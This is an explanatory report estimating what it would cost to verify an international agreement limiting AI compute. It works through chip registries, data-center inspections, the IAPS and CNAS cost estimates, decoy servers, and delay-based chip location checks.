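# What it would cost to verify international limits on AI compute

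## What would be checked, and which costs count

An international limit on AI compute would be an agreement among states to cap the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. Verification means checking that the parties comply. States have long done this under nuclear treaties, and an AI agreement would require similar spending on inspectors, monitoring equipment, and records of who holds which chips.

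As of December 2026, no international agreement limits AI compute, and no official body has estimated what verifying one would cost. The United States and China have discussed AI but have not published any text that would limit compute. The detailed proposals come from researchers and advocacy groups. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU* and found much the same measures in each, including on-site inspectors and registries of chip locations. They assessed the measures' technical feasibility but not their cost.

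Compute is the usual target for limits on AI development because it depends on chips, which are physical objects that few firms can make. Algorithms and trained models are harder to control because anyone can copy them in minutes. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues on these grounds for tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings.

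Compute is only a rough measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart call the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy for risk", and better algorithms let a developer do more with fewer chips. An agreement might therefore have to tighten its limits over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to grow more expensive as the limits tighten, since more actors would have enough chips to break the rules.

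In a verification scheme, the operator (some papers say "prover") is the company or state whose chips and data centers are checked. The verifier is the state or international body that checks the operator's declarations. The monitoring threshold is the amount of compute, at one site or in one training run, above which the agreement requires checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, which would leave universities and small firms alone. Scher and Thiergart are less sure that this is safe, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one large model together over a network. The verifier may therefore have to check fairly small data centers too.

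### The three verification tasks

A verifier has to know where the chips are, what the declared data centers are doing, and whether undeclared ones exist.

Locating the chips starts with operators declaring what they hold. Inspectors then visit and count the chips, and cameras show whether any leave the building afterward. The verifier records new chips at the factory and tracks them through packaging and sale to the data center. Scher and Thiergart say that inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access. They also describe a remote method, in which a chip answers signed messages from servers around the world and the response times limit where it could be, but this probably requires chips that are better protected against tampering than current ones.

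A verifier who knows where a chip is still needs to find out what it was used for. The approach in the literature is for the operator to log every job its chips ran and for the verifier to test the log, for instance by rerunning a sample of the jobs or by comparing the log with power readings and network traffic. The verifier then adds up the chip-hours to see whether any are unaccounted for. For example, if a site runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, it has 24 million chip-hours. If the checks account for 23 million of them, the missing million equals about four days of the whole site's work. Whether that is enough for a violation depends on the threshold and on how many other sites have hours missing.

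Undeclared data centers are the hardest of the three to check. The tools for finding them are satellite images, electricity records, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and espionage. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. They also report that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry through public sources, could name the owner of 15.7 million out of 20.2 million AI chips. Another 1.1 million went to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown holders. Some of the chips with unknown holders could be in a hidden facility.

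Good tracking of new chips would shrink this last problem. If every new chip were tracked, the verifier would need to search mainly for chips that existed before the agreement, and most of the expense of searching would come at the start. But that condition would be hard to meet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips from its figures for China, and Epoch AI has had to estimate smuggling separately, largely from indictments and press reports.

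### How many chips and data centers there are

Any cost estimate multiplies a price by a quantity, and the quantities are themselves estimates. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which counts chips by their computing power relative to one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. These figures are based on chip specifications, and chips can do better or worse in real use.

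The table's 2025 chip totals come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the share of world compute comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database. The figure for chips running in December 2026 is an extrapolation.

| Quantity | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide, cumulative | About 20 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 |
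| AI chips running | 12–16 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 |
| AI chips running, extrapolated | About 40 million H100-equivalents (20–60 million) | December 2026 |
| AI data centers in Epoch's database | 99 | Late 2026 |
| Power capacity of their computing equipment | 15.7 gigawatts | Late 2026 |
| Their share of the world's AI compute | 46% (90% interval: 30–79%) | December 3, 2026 |

Epoch AI put cumulative sales at about 16 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2025 and 20 million three months later, so about 4 million were sold in the last quarter. It also found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or some 26% a quarter. Extrapolating at that pace gives roughly 19 million more sold in the first three quarters of 2026. Chips take time to install, so about 39 million would be running in December 2026 if the lag is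 one quarter, and about 31 million if it is two. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times a year, which would turn 16 million into about 42 million in a year.

The wide range comes from the data centers. The five largest sites hold 4.9 million H100-equivalents on 4.4 gigawatts, or about 1,100 per megawatt. If all 99 sites were as dense, they would hold 17 million, and dividing by Epoch's 46% would give 37 million for the world. Using the ends of Epoch's interval instead gives 22 and 57 million. This is not an independent check, because Epoch derived the 46% from its own sales data. Older sites also probably hold less compute per megawatt, which would make the 17 million too high. Figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) imply 44 million as early as July, but they include sites still under construction.

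Epoch's data also have smaller faults. They cover five chip designers, which make the large majority of AI chips but not all of them, and they don't subtract chips that owners have retired. Most of the intervals for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. H100-equivalents also measure computing power rather than the number of chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 chips for Google in the third quarter of 2026, which counted as 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Each physical chip needs a registry entry or a seal, and a stock of 40 million equivalents may be something like 20 million physical chips.

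The data centers vary widely in size. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division, has almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts, while the smallest sites in the database draw under 50 megawatts. Huawei's center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Most of the checking would take place in a few countries. Epoch estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

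Epoch finds these data centers through news reports, building permits and satellite images, and often estimates their power by counting the cooling units outside. Its analysis suggests that such an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch defines a "data center" as a group of buildings with one owner or operator, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, so inspecting a single entry can take a long time.

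The world has more AI data centers than these 99. Liang reported just over 60 in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 in September. Much of that rise must reflect wider searching, since nobody builds dozens of such sites in a few months. If the 99 sites have 46% of the world's AI compute, and the rest is equally efficient, another 18 gigawatts or so is elsewhere. That could be about 370 sites of 50 megawatts or 1,800 sites of 10 megawatts. Nobody has published how that capacity is actually divided among sites, and a verifier's workload depends heavily on this once the monitoring threshold is low enough to cover more than the giant sites.

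### Four kinds of cost, and the cost of the limit

The international body's budget is the easiest cost to picture. It pays for inspectors and analysts, their travel, and maintaining the chip registry. A comparison with existing inspectorates covers little beyond this budget.

Operators would pay for staff to prepare declarations and escort inspectors. Depending on the agreement, they might also have to buy and install network taps (devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing between chips), power sensors and tamper-proof enclosures. Baker and colleagues add that insecure AI chips may need replacing. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so replacing a million of them would cost tens of billions.

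National governments would also have costs that would not appear in any treaty budget. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites, customs officers would look for smuggled chips, and other staff would run whistleblower programs. Governments already do some of this, so it is hard to say how much spending an agreement would add.

The checks also use up computing capacity. Rerunning a sample of declared jobs takes chips away from other work, and so does halting a cluster while inspectors count its chips. Even a small percentage can be a lot of capacity. One percent of 40 million H100-equivalents is 400,000, more than the 300,000 at Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that the AI company Anthropic has agreed to rent.

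All four differ from the cost of the limit itself, which is the AI development that states give up. If an agreement forbids a training run, the world loses whatever that run would have produced, even if verification is free. But when an operator pauses a permitted run for two days for an inspection, the resulting loss is a cost of verification.

Some costs are hard to assign to either verification or the limit itself. Under the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, operators switch off hardware wherever checks cannot give enough assurance. The idle chips are a cost of verification if their work was lawful and a cost of the limit if it was not, but they are switched off because nobody can tell which. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to restrict the data flowing in and out of groups of chips is also hard to classify, because it both verifies the rule and enforces it. The chips could still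 answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

Mixing one-time and annual costs also causes confusion. A network tap is a capital cost, which the operator pays once, while an inspector's salary is an annual cost. Adding the two makes sense only after spreading the tap's price over the years it will last.

Much of the verification literature describes costs only in words. In the appendix to their report, Scher and Thiergart include an "Implementation Cost" entry for each mechanism, but in most entries they say little more than that the cost is small or the mechanism is expensive. Baker and colleagues likewise call whistleblower programs "relatively simple" and say that power sensors would probably require separate trusted computing clusters for the analysis. These judgments help in choosing what to develop first but are not much help in setting a budget, because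 "small" could mean small compared with an inspectorate's annual spending or with AI investment, which Epoch expected to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Totals based on such judgments vary widely, partly because each author has had to convert the words into dollars.

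## Periodic inspections of data centers

On-site inspection is the oldest of the proposed checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its hardware, rates it as ready to use but notes that visits take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. A year of inspections costs the number of visits times the cost of each visit. Labor raises the cost of each visit, and closer monitoring requires more visits.

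The most detailed description of an inspection comes from work on US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, already sends officers abroad to check whether exported goods are where the buyer promised. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adapts these checks to data centers and suggests they could also serve an international agreement.

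### What happens on a visit

At the start of a visit, the operator sends the inspectors a list of its chips with serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping records, and the names of the staff who will show them around. Inspectors need the list to confirm that each chip is where it should be. Without a good list, they might still notice a large fraud, for example if the building is too small for the number of chips the operator bought.

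The inspectorate then picks a site and a date. Random choice and short notice leave the operator less time to move chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that an operator could also explain away a missing chip by claiming it had left for another site the day before. Requiring chips to stay at a site for some minimum period would rule out that excuse.

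Travel costs depend on who inspects. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 arms control treaties and found that the parties to bilateral treaties inspect each other 95% of the time. If a US–China agreement followed that pattern, most inspection teams would have to cross the Pacific. A multilateral body or a private firm could keep staff closer to the sites.

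At the site, the inspectors count the servers, choose a random sample of serial numbers and ask to see those chips. This is enough to detect whether many chips are missing. To find undeclared chips, according to Baker's 2023 paper, they also have to search rooms that supposedly hold none. Some inspectors must watch the exits so that staff can't carry chips into a room the team has already searched. To find altered chips, the inspectors must examine each chip in the sample more closely.

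Seals can save some of this work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites as a precedent the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material. If the seal on a rack is intact, the chips inside should be the same ones as at the last inspection, and the inspector can skip them. But operators have to open racks for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study in which a US supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its AI chips a year. At that rate, in a site with 72 chips to a rack, operators would have to break the seals on more than a quarter of the racks every year just to replace chips.

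Finally, the inspectors write a report that lists the chips they checked, any discrepancies, and the operator's explanations. It includes photographs marked with the time and place.

Someone then has to act on the report, which also takes staff. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers 642 checks on goods exported to China and Hong Kong over five years. The bureau had never carried out 23 of them. Another 76 were still open past the deadline, half for more than a year, although staff are supposed to submit results within 10 days. In 13 cases with bad or inconclusive results, nobody had put the companies on a watch list. One reason was that the bureau's software couldn't alert anyone to overdue cases, so officials had to look through them one by one. An inspectorate that budgets only for the visits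 could easily end up with a similar backlog.

### The IAPS estimate

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Aarne and Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates what such visits would cost. It proposes requiring importers of certain American goods, including AI chips, to hire private auditors. BIS would accredit the auditors and approve their plans. BIS is too small to do the audits itself. It makes about 1,500 checks a year across all controlled goods and has one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

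According to Aarne and Grunewald, about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if larger sites get more visits. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of what the chips cost to buy. The summary of their working paper gives these totals rather than unit prices, but the unit prices follow from them:

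| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per year, per million chips | 70 × 12 | 840 |
| Cost per visit | $2.5 million ÷ 840 | About $3,000 |
| Purchase value of a million chips | $2.5 million ÷ 0.005% | $50 billion |
| Price of one chip | $50 billion ÷ 1 million | $50,000 |
| Inspection cost per chip, per year | $2.5 million ÷ 1 million | $2.50 |

The 0.005% estimate covers one year of inspections. If the chips last five years, inspections over their lifetime would cost 0.025% of the price. Aarne and Grunewald wanted to show that auditing would hardly burden the companies that buy AI chips. That conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, but a treaty budget needs a more precise figure.

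They separately estimate that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to oversee the auditors. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the full cost of a BIS employee at about $300,000 a year. At that price, the oversight team would cost $1.8–4.2 million a year. With a million chips under audit, supervising the auditors could cost as much as the audits, though the team would not have to grow in proportion to the number of chips. The summary doesn't list the operators' staff time among the costs.

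Aarne and Grunewald call $2.5 million an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. That reasoning is sensible for commercial auditing of exports, but it doesn't apply to an international agreement, where the visits would be harder and the other side might be a government.

The estimate also leaves out any check on what the chips are doing. For AI chips, an export auditor mainly confirms that the buyer still has them and that they haven't gone to a forbidden country.

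### How many visits it takes

A simple model shows where a number like 840 could come from. It is an illustration, and not necessarily the method that Aarne and Grunewald used. Suppose that all sites are alike, that inspectors choose among them at random without regard to when they last went, and that one visit is enough to notice missing chips. Then:

visits per year = number of sites × ln(1 / (1 − P)) ÷ T

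Here P is the desired chance of detection, T is the time allowed in years, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 95% chance of detection within six months, the logarithm is about 3 and T is 0.5, so each site needs about six visits a year. The 840 visits would then cover 140 sites of about 7,000 chips each.

The table applies the formula to three site counts. The first includes only the 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database. The other two add the capacity missing from the database, treated as either 370 sites of 50 megawatts each or 1,800 sites of 10 megawatts each.

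| Chance of detection | Time allowed | Visits per site per year | 99 sites | About 470 sites | About 1,900 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months | 1.4 | 140 | 650 | 2,600 |
| 90% | 6 months | 4.6 | 460 | 2,200 | 8,700 |
| 95% | 12 months | 3.0 | 300 | 1,400 | 5,700 |
| 95% | 6 months | 6.0 | 590 | 2,800 | 11,400 |
| 95% | 3 months | 12.0 | 1,190 | 5,600 | 22,800 |
| 99% | 6 months | 9.2 | 910 | 4,300 | 17,500 |

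Halving the time allowed for detecting a violation doubles the number of visits needed. Raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% increases the number by about half. The number of sites matters most, because it could vary by a factor of almost 20 depending on the minimum size of data center the agreement covers.

In this model, the number of chips affects the number of visits only if it changes the number of sites, so scaling up the IAPS estimate by chip count probably overstates the visits needed. If the world has 20 million physical AI chips, scaling by chips gives 16,800 visits and $50 million a year. With 470 sites, the model gives 2,800 visits, or about $8 million at $3,000 each, because each site would hold an average of more than 40,000 chips instead of 7,000. Larger sites take longer to inspect, which would offset some of the saving.

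Six random visits a year per site is a lot by the standards of existing inspectorates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. The IAEA can make fewer visits because it also uses cameras and seals between them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, with continuous monitoring as the main check and inspectors visiting the largest sites and any others where something looks wrong.

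A fixed schedule of one inspection every six months would also reduce the number of visits to each site, from six a year to two. But after each visit, the operator would know that it had almost six months before the next one. Random timing costs three times as much in this example, but it keeps the operator uncertain about when the next visit will come.

#### A random chip and a chosen one

Aarne and Grunewald set their detection target for a random chip, which takes fewer visits to meet than a target for every site. Suppose that ten large sites hold 90% of the chips and 100 small sites hold the rest. Visiting all 110 sites six times a year would take about 660 visits. If inspectors instead visited each large site about nine times a year and each small one slightly less than twice, they would need only 270 visits and would still have a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within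 six months.

For a chip at a small site, however, the chance would be only 59%. A cheater would presumably take chips from these sites. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many chips they could collect before anyone noticed. If the small sites hold a few hundred chips each, a cheater would have to empty many of them to get enough for a large training run, and the risk of detection would grow with each one. If they hold 5,000 each, one or two sites might be enough.

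The model also assumes that a visit always reveals the diversion. Aarne and Grunewald describe visits in which inspectors count the servers and then look closely at a few of them. That should reveal that a hundred servers are gone, but it would probably miss a single chip removed from inside a server. If a visit has only a 50% chance of revealing the diversion, inspectors need twice as many visits for the same result.

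### What a visit would cost under a treaty

A $3,000 visit has to be short and local. If a BIS employee costs $300,000 a year and works 220 days, one working day costs about $1,400. $3,000 therefore covers two people for one day, with a few hundred dollars left for transport. A private auditing firm with an office in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur could inspect a nearby data center with a few thousand chips for that amount, especially if it visited several sites on one trip.

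An inspection team under an international agreement would need more people and more time, because it would have to count chips, search other rooms and watch the exits at the same time. For example, four inspectors who each spend two days traveling, two days on site and one day on the report would work a total of 20 days, which would cost about $27,000 at the same rate. Flights and hotels at $2,500 per person would bring the total to about $37,000, or 12 times the export auditors' price.

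At that price, six visits a year would cost about $22 million for 99 sites, $104 million for 470, and $421 million for 1,900. At $3,000 a visit, the same three programs would cost $1.8 million, $8.4 million and $34 million. The total cost therefore depends as much on the assumed team size and visit duration as on the number of sites.

Two days may also be too short for the largest data centers, and a team of four could not watch all the exits of a campus with many buildings. But counting chips and reading serial numbers doesn't require machine learning experts, so an inspectorate could hire inspectors without matching the salaries at AI companies. It could also station people permanently at the few biggest sites, which would reduce travel costs.

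Remote inspection is another way to save money. Avellar and Grunewald describe video tours in which an auditor tells the operator's staff where to walk and which racks to open, and might ask them to hold up a code to show that the video is live. They rate these tours, and fixed cameras, as less effective than a visit, partly because AI can now generate convincing fake video. They suggest using remote checks routinely and sending people to high-risk sites or wherever the results look odd. Nobody has published a price for this combination, but it would replace many trips with a few hours of an auditor's time.

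A treaty may not be able to rely on private auditors. Under Aarne and Grunewald's proposal, the importer hires the auditor, and BIS can punish an auditor who doesn't follow the approved plan. If the operator belongs to or depends on a government, that government could pressure any auditor working in its territory. Other states would probably insist that they or an international body choose the inspectors.

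There is also a limit to what more visits can achieve. Baker's 2023 review of the history of nuclear safeguards found no case in which a state diverted a significant amount of nuclear material from a declared facility under full IAEA safeguards. States that cheated mostly built secret facilities. The IAEA investigated such facilities in four states, and in three of them it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. This suggests that inspections deter cheating at the sites inspectors visit, and that beyond some point, money would be better spent searching for undeclared data centers than adding visits to declared ones.

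### Decoy servers

Inspectors have already faced deliberate deception over AI chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with diverting American AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas in place of the real servers to get through an audit by the manufacturer, and later reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

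Counting boxes and reading labels is the cheapest kind of inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also check the credentials of everyone they meet, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and make sure the equipment works. A stronger test is cryptographic attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key built into it. They suggest screening by serial number first and then confirming the result with attestation, but warn that this takes more time and resources.

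How much more depends on the share of servers that are fake. If every server is fake, testing one is enough. A more careful cheater would mix a few fakes in with real servers. The following figures assume that a check takes ten minutes, that staff time costs about $170 an hour (based on the same $300,000 a year), and that the inspectors want a 95% chance of testing at least one fake.

| Share of the equipment that is fake | Random checks needed | Staff time | Added cost per visit |
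|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 minutes | About $30 |
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours | About $800 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours | About $8,500 |

The ten-minute figure is a guess. CNAS allows about ten minutes to examine a chip on a desk, but opening a server in a working data center could take longer.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are fake and hardly at all on the size of the site. At a site with 7,000 chips, 1% is 70 chips, and the verifier may not need to find so few. At Colossus 2, 1% is about 15,000 H100-equivalents, roughly three times the size of the smaller clusters that Scher and Thiergart worry about. So the long version of the test makes sense at the largest sites, which are few. Even using it at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would add about $5 million a year, assuming six visits to each site and an extra $8,500 per visit.

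Attestation could make the test faster, because software can check thousands of chips over a network at once. But inspectors would have to be sure that the responses come from the chips being inspected, not from real chips in another building that are wired to decoys in the room.

### The CNAS proposal: checking chips instead of sites

The CNAS paper, by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposes a cheaper check. BIS would keep a registry of exported AI chips and pick some at random every two weeks. The owners would mail those chips to the nearest of 30 US commercial offices around the world, where BIS staff would examine them and send them back. The deadline would be too short to smuggle a chip back out of China, so a chip that arrived on time would be shown to have been in the right country. Grunewald also co-wrote the IAPS estimate, so the two sources are not independent.

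The aim is to detect large-scale smuggling, which Fist and Grunewald define as 10,000 chips or more. If S is the total number of exported chips, N the number smuggled and p the desired chance of detection, the number of random checks is:

ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of a million chips have been smuggled, inspectors must check 229 chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Doing that every six months takes about 460 checks a year, rounded up to 500, or one chip in 2,000. If the total grows to 10 million chips and the program still aims to detect 10,000 smuggled ones, it needs about 5,000 checks a year.

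Most of the cost is fixed. Fist and Grunewald budget $9.9 million a year for three staff in a central office and one in each of the 30 local offices. Equipment adds $120,000, and a reserve of 100 chips, which BIS would lend to owners while theirs are away, adds $800,000. Each check adds about $200 for shipping and handling. The total is $10.9 million a year for 500 checks and $11.8 million for 5,000.

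They describe a program with room for 30,000 checks a year, but the quoted $10–12 million doesn't cover the cost of doing that many. At $200 each, 30,000 checks would bring the total to almost $17 million.

The last row of this table extends both estimates to 20 million chips.

| | IAPS export auditors | CNAS random chip checks |
|---|---|---|
| What one inspection covers | A site | A single chip |
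| Goal within six months | 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip | 90% chance of detecting that 10,000 chips are missing |
| Inspections a year per million chips | 840 | 500 |
| Annual cost for 1 million chips | $2.5 million | $10.9 million |
| Annual cost for 20 million chips | $50 million | $12.8 million |

The CNAS program costs more for a million chips but much less for 20 million, because its staff costs hardly grow with the number of chips. It also provides less assurance, since the chance that BIS would ask to see any particular chip within six months is only about 1 in 4,000.

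Sampling works well against large-scale smuggling. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled to China in 2024. If 5 million exported chips had been in a registry, about 80 random requests would have had a 90% chance of reaching at least one smuggled chip.

The burden on data centers would be small, though probably not as small as Fist and Grunewald first thought. They expected about 100 of every 2,000 chips to fail each year, so sending in one more would hardly matter. The 0.45% replacement rate from the supercomputing center implies about nine replacements a year, and sending in one more chip would still be a modest addition.

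For an international agreement, a more serious weakness of mailing in chips is that it wouldn't reveal whether a state had broken a limit on AI compute by moving chips from a declared data center to a secret one in the same country. The method can show that a chip is in the right country, because getting it across a border takes time. But when a request came, the state could drive the chip from the secret site to the nearest office. To catch that, inspectors would have to see the chip at the declared site, which brings back the cost of travel.

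CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) again proposed random inspections to BIS, but the 2025 CNAS paper does not include them among its six recommendations. It instead recommends that exporters notify BIS when controlled chips change hands, and that chip designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China. Avellar and Grunewald returned to the idea of random inspections in 2026 and rated random requests with a deadline of 24 to 48 hours as highly effective. They would start in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because each office would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a fake chip.

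## Chip registries and remote location checks

Inspectors would check chips against a chip registry, which records each chip's identity, owner and declared location. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024) suggests that an entry could hold a serial number, the buyer's name and the site or country where the chip will run. Mobile networks already use something similar. Each phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones.

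Comparing sales records with the chips on site can reveal large gaps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's catalog of Megaspeed's sites showed the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as alleged smuggling, but its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

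### From the factory to the scrapyard

A registry entry begins at the factory, where the chipmaker gives the chip a serial number and a secret signing key. A later document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes storing a signed certificate in a security module on the chip so the registry can recognize the chip over a network.

The chip then changes hands, often several times. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that a chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. If each seller knows only its own customer, nobody knows where the chip ended up. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen (September 2026), therefore recommends making one organization responsible for knowing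 every chip's intended location through all its resales.

After installation, the owner has to report when a chip moves, breaks or changes owners. Nobody has published a price for creating or updating an entry. The rough estimates in the table below assume 20 million chips in the registry, 10 million new ones a year, and staff time at $170 an hour. They also assume that 5% of chips move or change owners each year, and that 0.45% fail, the replacement rate at the US supercomputing center.

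| Event | Chips a year | Cost at 5 minutes per chip | Cost at 5 minutes per batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | 10 million | $142 million | $1.4 million |
| Moves and resales | 1 million | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Failures | 90,000 | $1.3 million | $13,000 |
| Total | About 11 million | $157 million | $1.6 million |

That is between 8 cents and $8 per chip per year across the 20 million chips. The lower figure is more realistic, because chipmakers can upload serial numbers as a file and data centers can do the same with their inventories. Neither figure includes the registry's software or the time operators spend reporting.

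Keeping the registry accurate is harder than filling it. An operator could report a working chip as broken and send it to a secret site. At 90,000 failures a year, false reports could hide enough chips for 18 clusters of 5,000, the size that worries Scher and Thiergart. The verifier therefore needs to see the dead chips. Mailing them in one at a time would cost $18 million a year, at the $200 per chip that Fist and Grunewald allow for shipping and handling. Operators could instead keep the dead chips in a sealed room until the next inspection, which would cost much less.

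### How a delay-based location check works

Chip owners report the registry's locations themselves, so the verifier needs a way to check them between visits. GPS is a poor choice because its signals may not reach chips inside a data center, and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes them. IAPS recommends measuring message delays instead. No message can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away a chip can be.

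A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The signature shows which chip answered, and the server measures how long the round trip took. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

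IAPS illustrates this with measured delays between cities. Suppose a company registers a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The reply arrives after 9.33 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 kilometers from Osaka and can't be in China. If the company has secretly sold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the reply takes about 48.5 milliseconds, and the limit becomes 4,848 kilometers. The chip could then be in China, and someone should investigate.

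A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved, because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS notes that messages from Seoul take about as long to reach Shanghai as they do to reach Bratislava, which is nine times farther away. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends sending about 20 messages, using the fastest reply, and flagging a chip only if the results look suspicious for hours or days.

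An operator can easily slow replies down, but speeding them up is difficult. A radio or laser link could be faster than fiber, since light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond through air. The verifier could guard against this by using the higher speed in the calculation, but the limit for the Tokyo chip would then be 1,400 kilometers, which just includes Shanghai. IAPS tried the stricter rule on real delays and found that it might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time. More landmarks would help, because a server in Tokyo would get a much quicker reply.

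The method also depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A decoy in Tokyo could then respond to location checks meant for a chip in Shanghai. They propose identifying chips by small hardware differences instead. In small tests, this method recognized up to 100% of chips.

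#### Finding the country or finding the building

Export controls mainly require knowing which country a chip is in. Sheng, Sevani and colleagues' *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) reports locating devices to within 100 kilometers across much of the area tested. That precision is enough for most countries, although data centers near a border need more landmarks.

Under an international agreement, this accuracy would leave the same gap as mailing in chips. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometers covers an area about the size of Belgium, which could contain both a declared data center and a secret one. Putting a landmark inside each declared data center would narrow the area, because a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds means the chip is within 10 kilometers of the landmark. But the verifier would have to know exactly how long the chip takes to sign its reply, since an error of one millisecond would throw off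 the distance estimate by 100 kilometers.

A chip also has to be switched on and connected to respond. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method reveals little about chips in shipping or storage. It also might not work in a high-security data center without an internet connection, unless the operator allowed a landmark inside.

### The IAPS estimate of under $1 million

In a 2024 IAPS report, Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They wanted to show that chipmakers could start experimenting soon, at least with chips at high risk of smuggling. They call the estimate "extremely tentative" and give the prices behind it in a footnote: $1,500–3,000 to set up each landmark server, and $2,000–6,500 a year for data center fees and maintenance. They expected the scheme to need several dozen servers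 at most.

The first row of this table reconstructs their total with 36 servers. The other two rows apply the same prices to larger networks, one with 450 landmarks, the number Sheng and colleagues used for the United States, and one with a landmark at each of 1,900 data centers.

| Landmark servers | Set-up cost | Annual cost | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | $54,000–108,000 | $72,000–234,000 | $270,000–810,000 |
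| 450 | $0.7–1.4 million | $0.9–2.9 million | $3.4–10 million |
| 1,900 | $2.9–5.7 million | $3.8–12 million | $14–43 million |

The $1 million figure is therefore reasonable for a few dozen servers over three years, but at the higher prices it would not cover five years. Even the largest network costs less per year than visiting 1,900 sites six times each, which came to $34 million with the cheapest inspections.

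But the footnote covers only the cost of the servers. It doesn't include the registry, the engineers who would write and test the chips' software, or the staff who would follow up on suspicious results. A million dollars would pay for about four BIS employees for a year.

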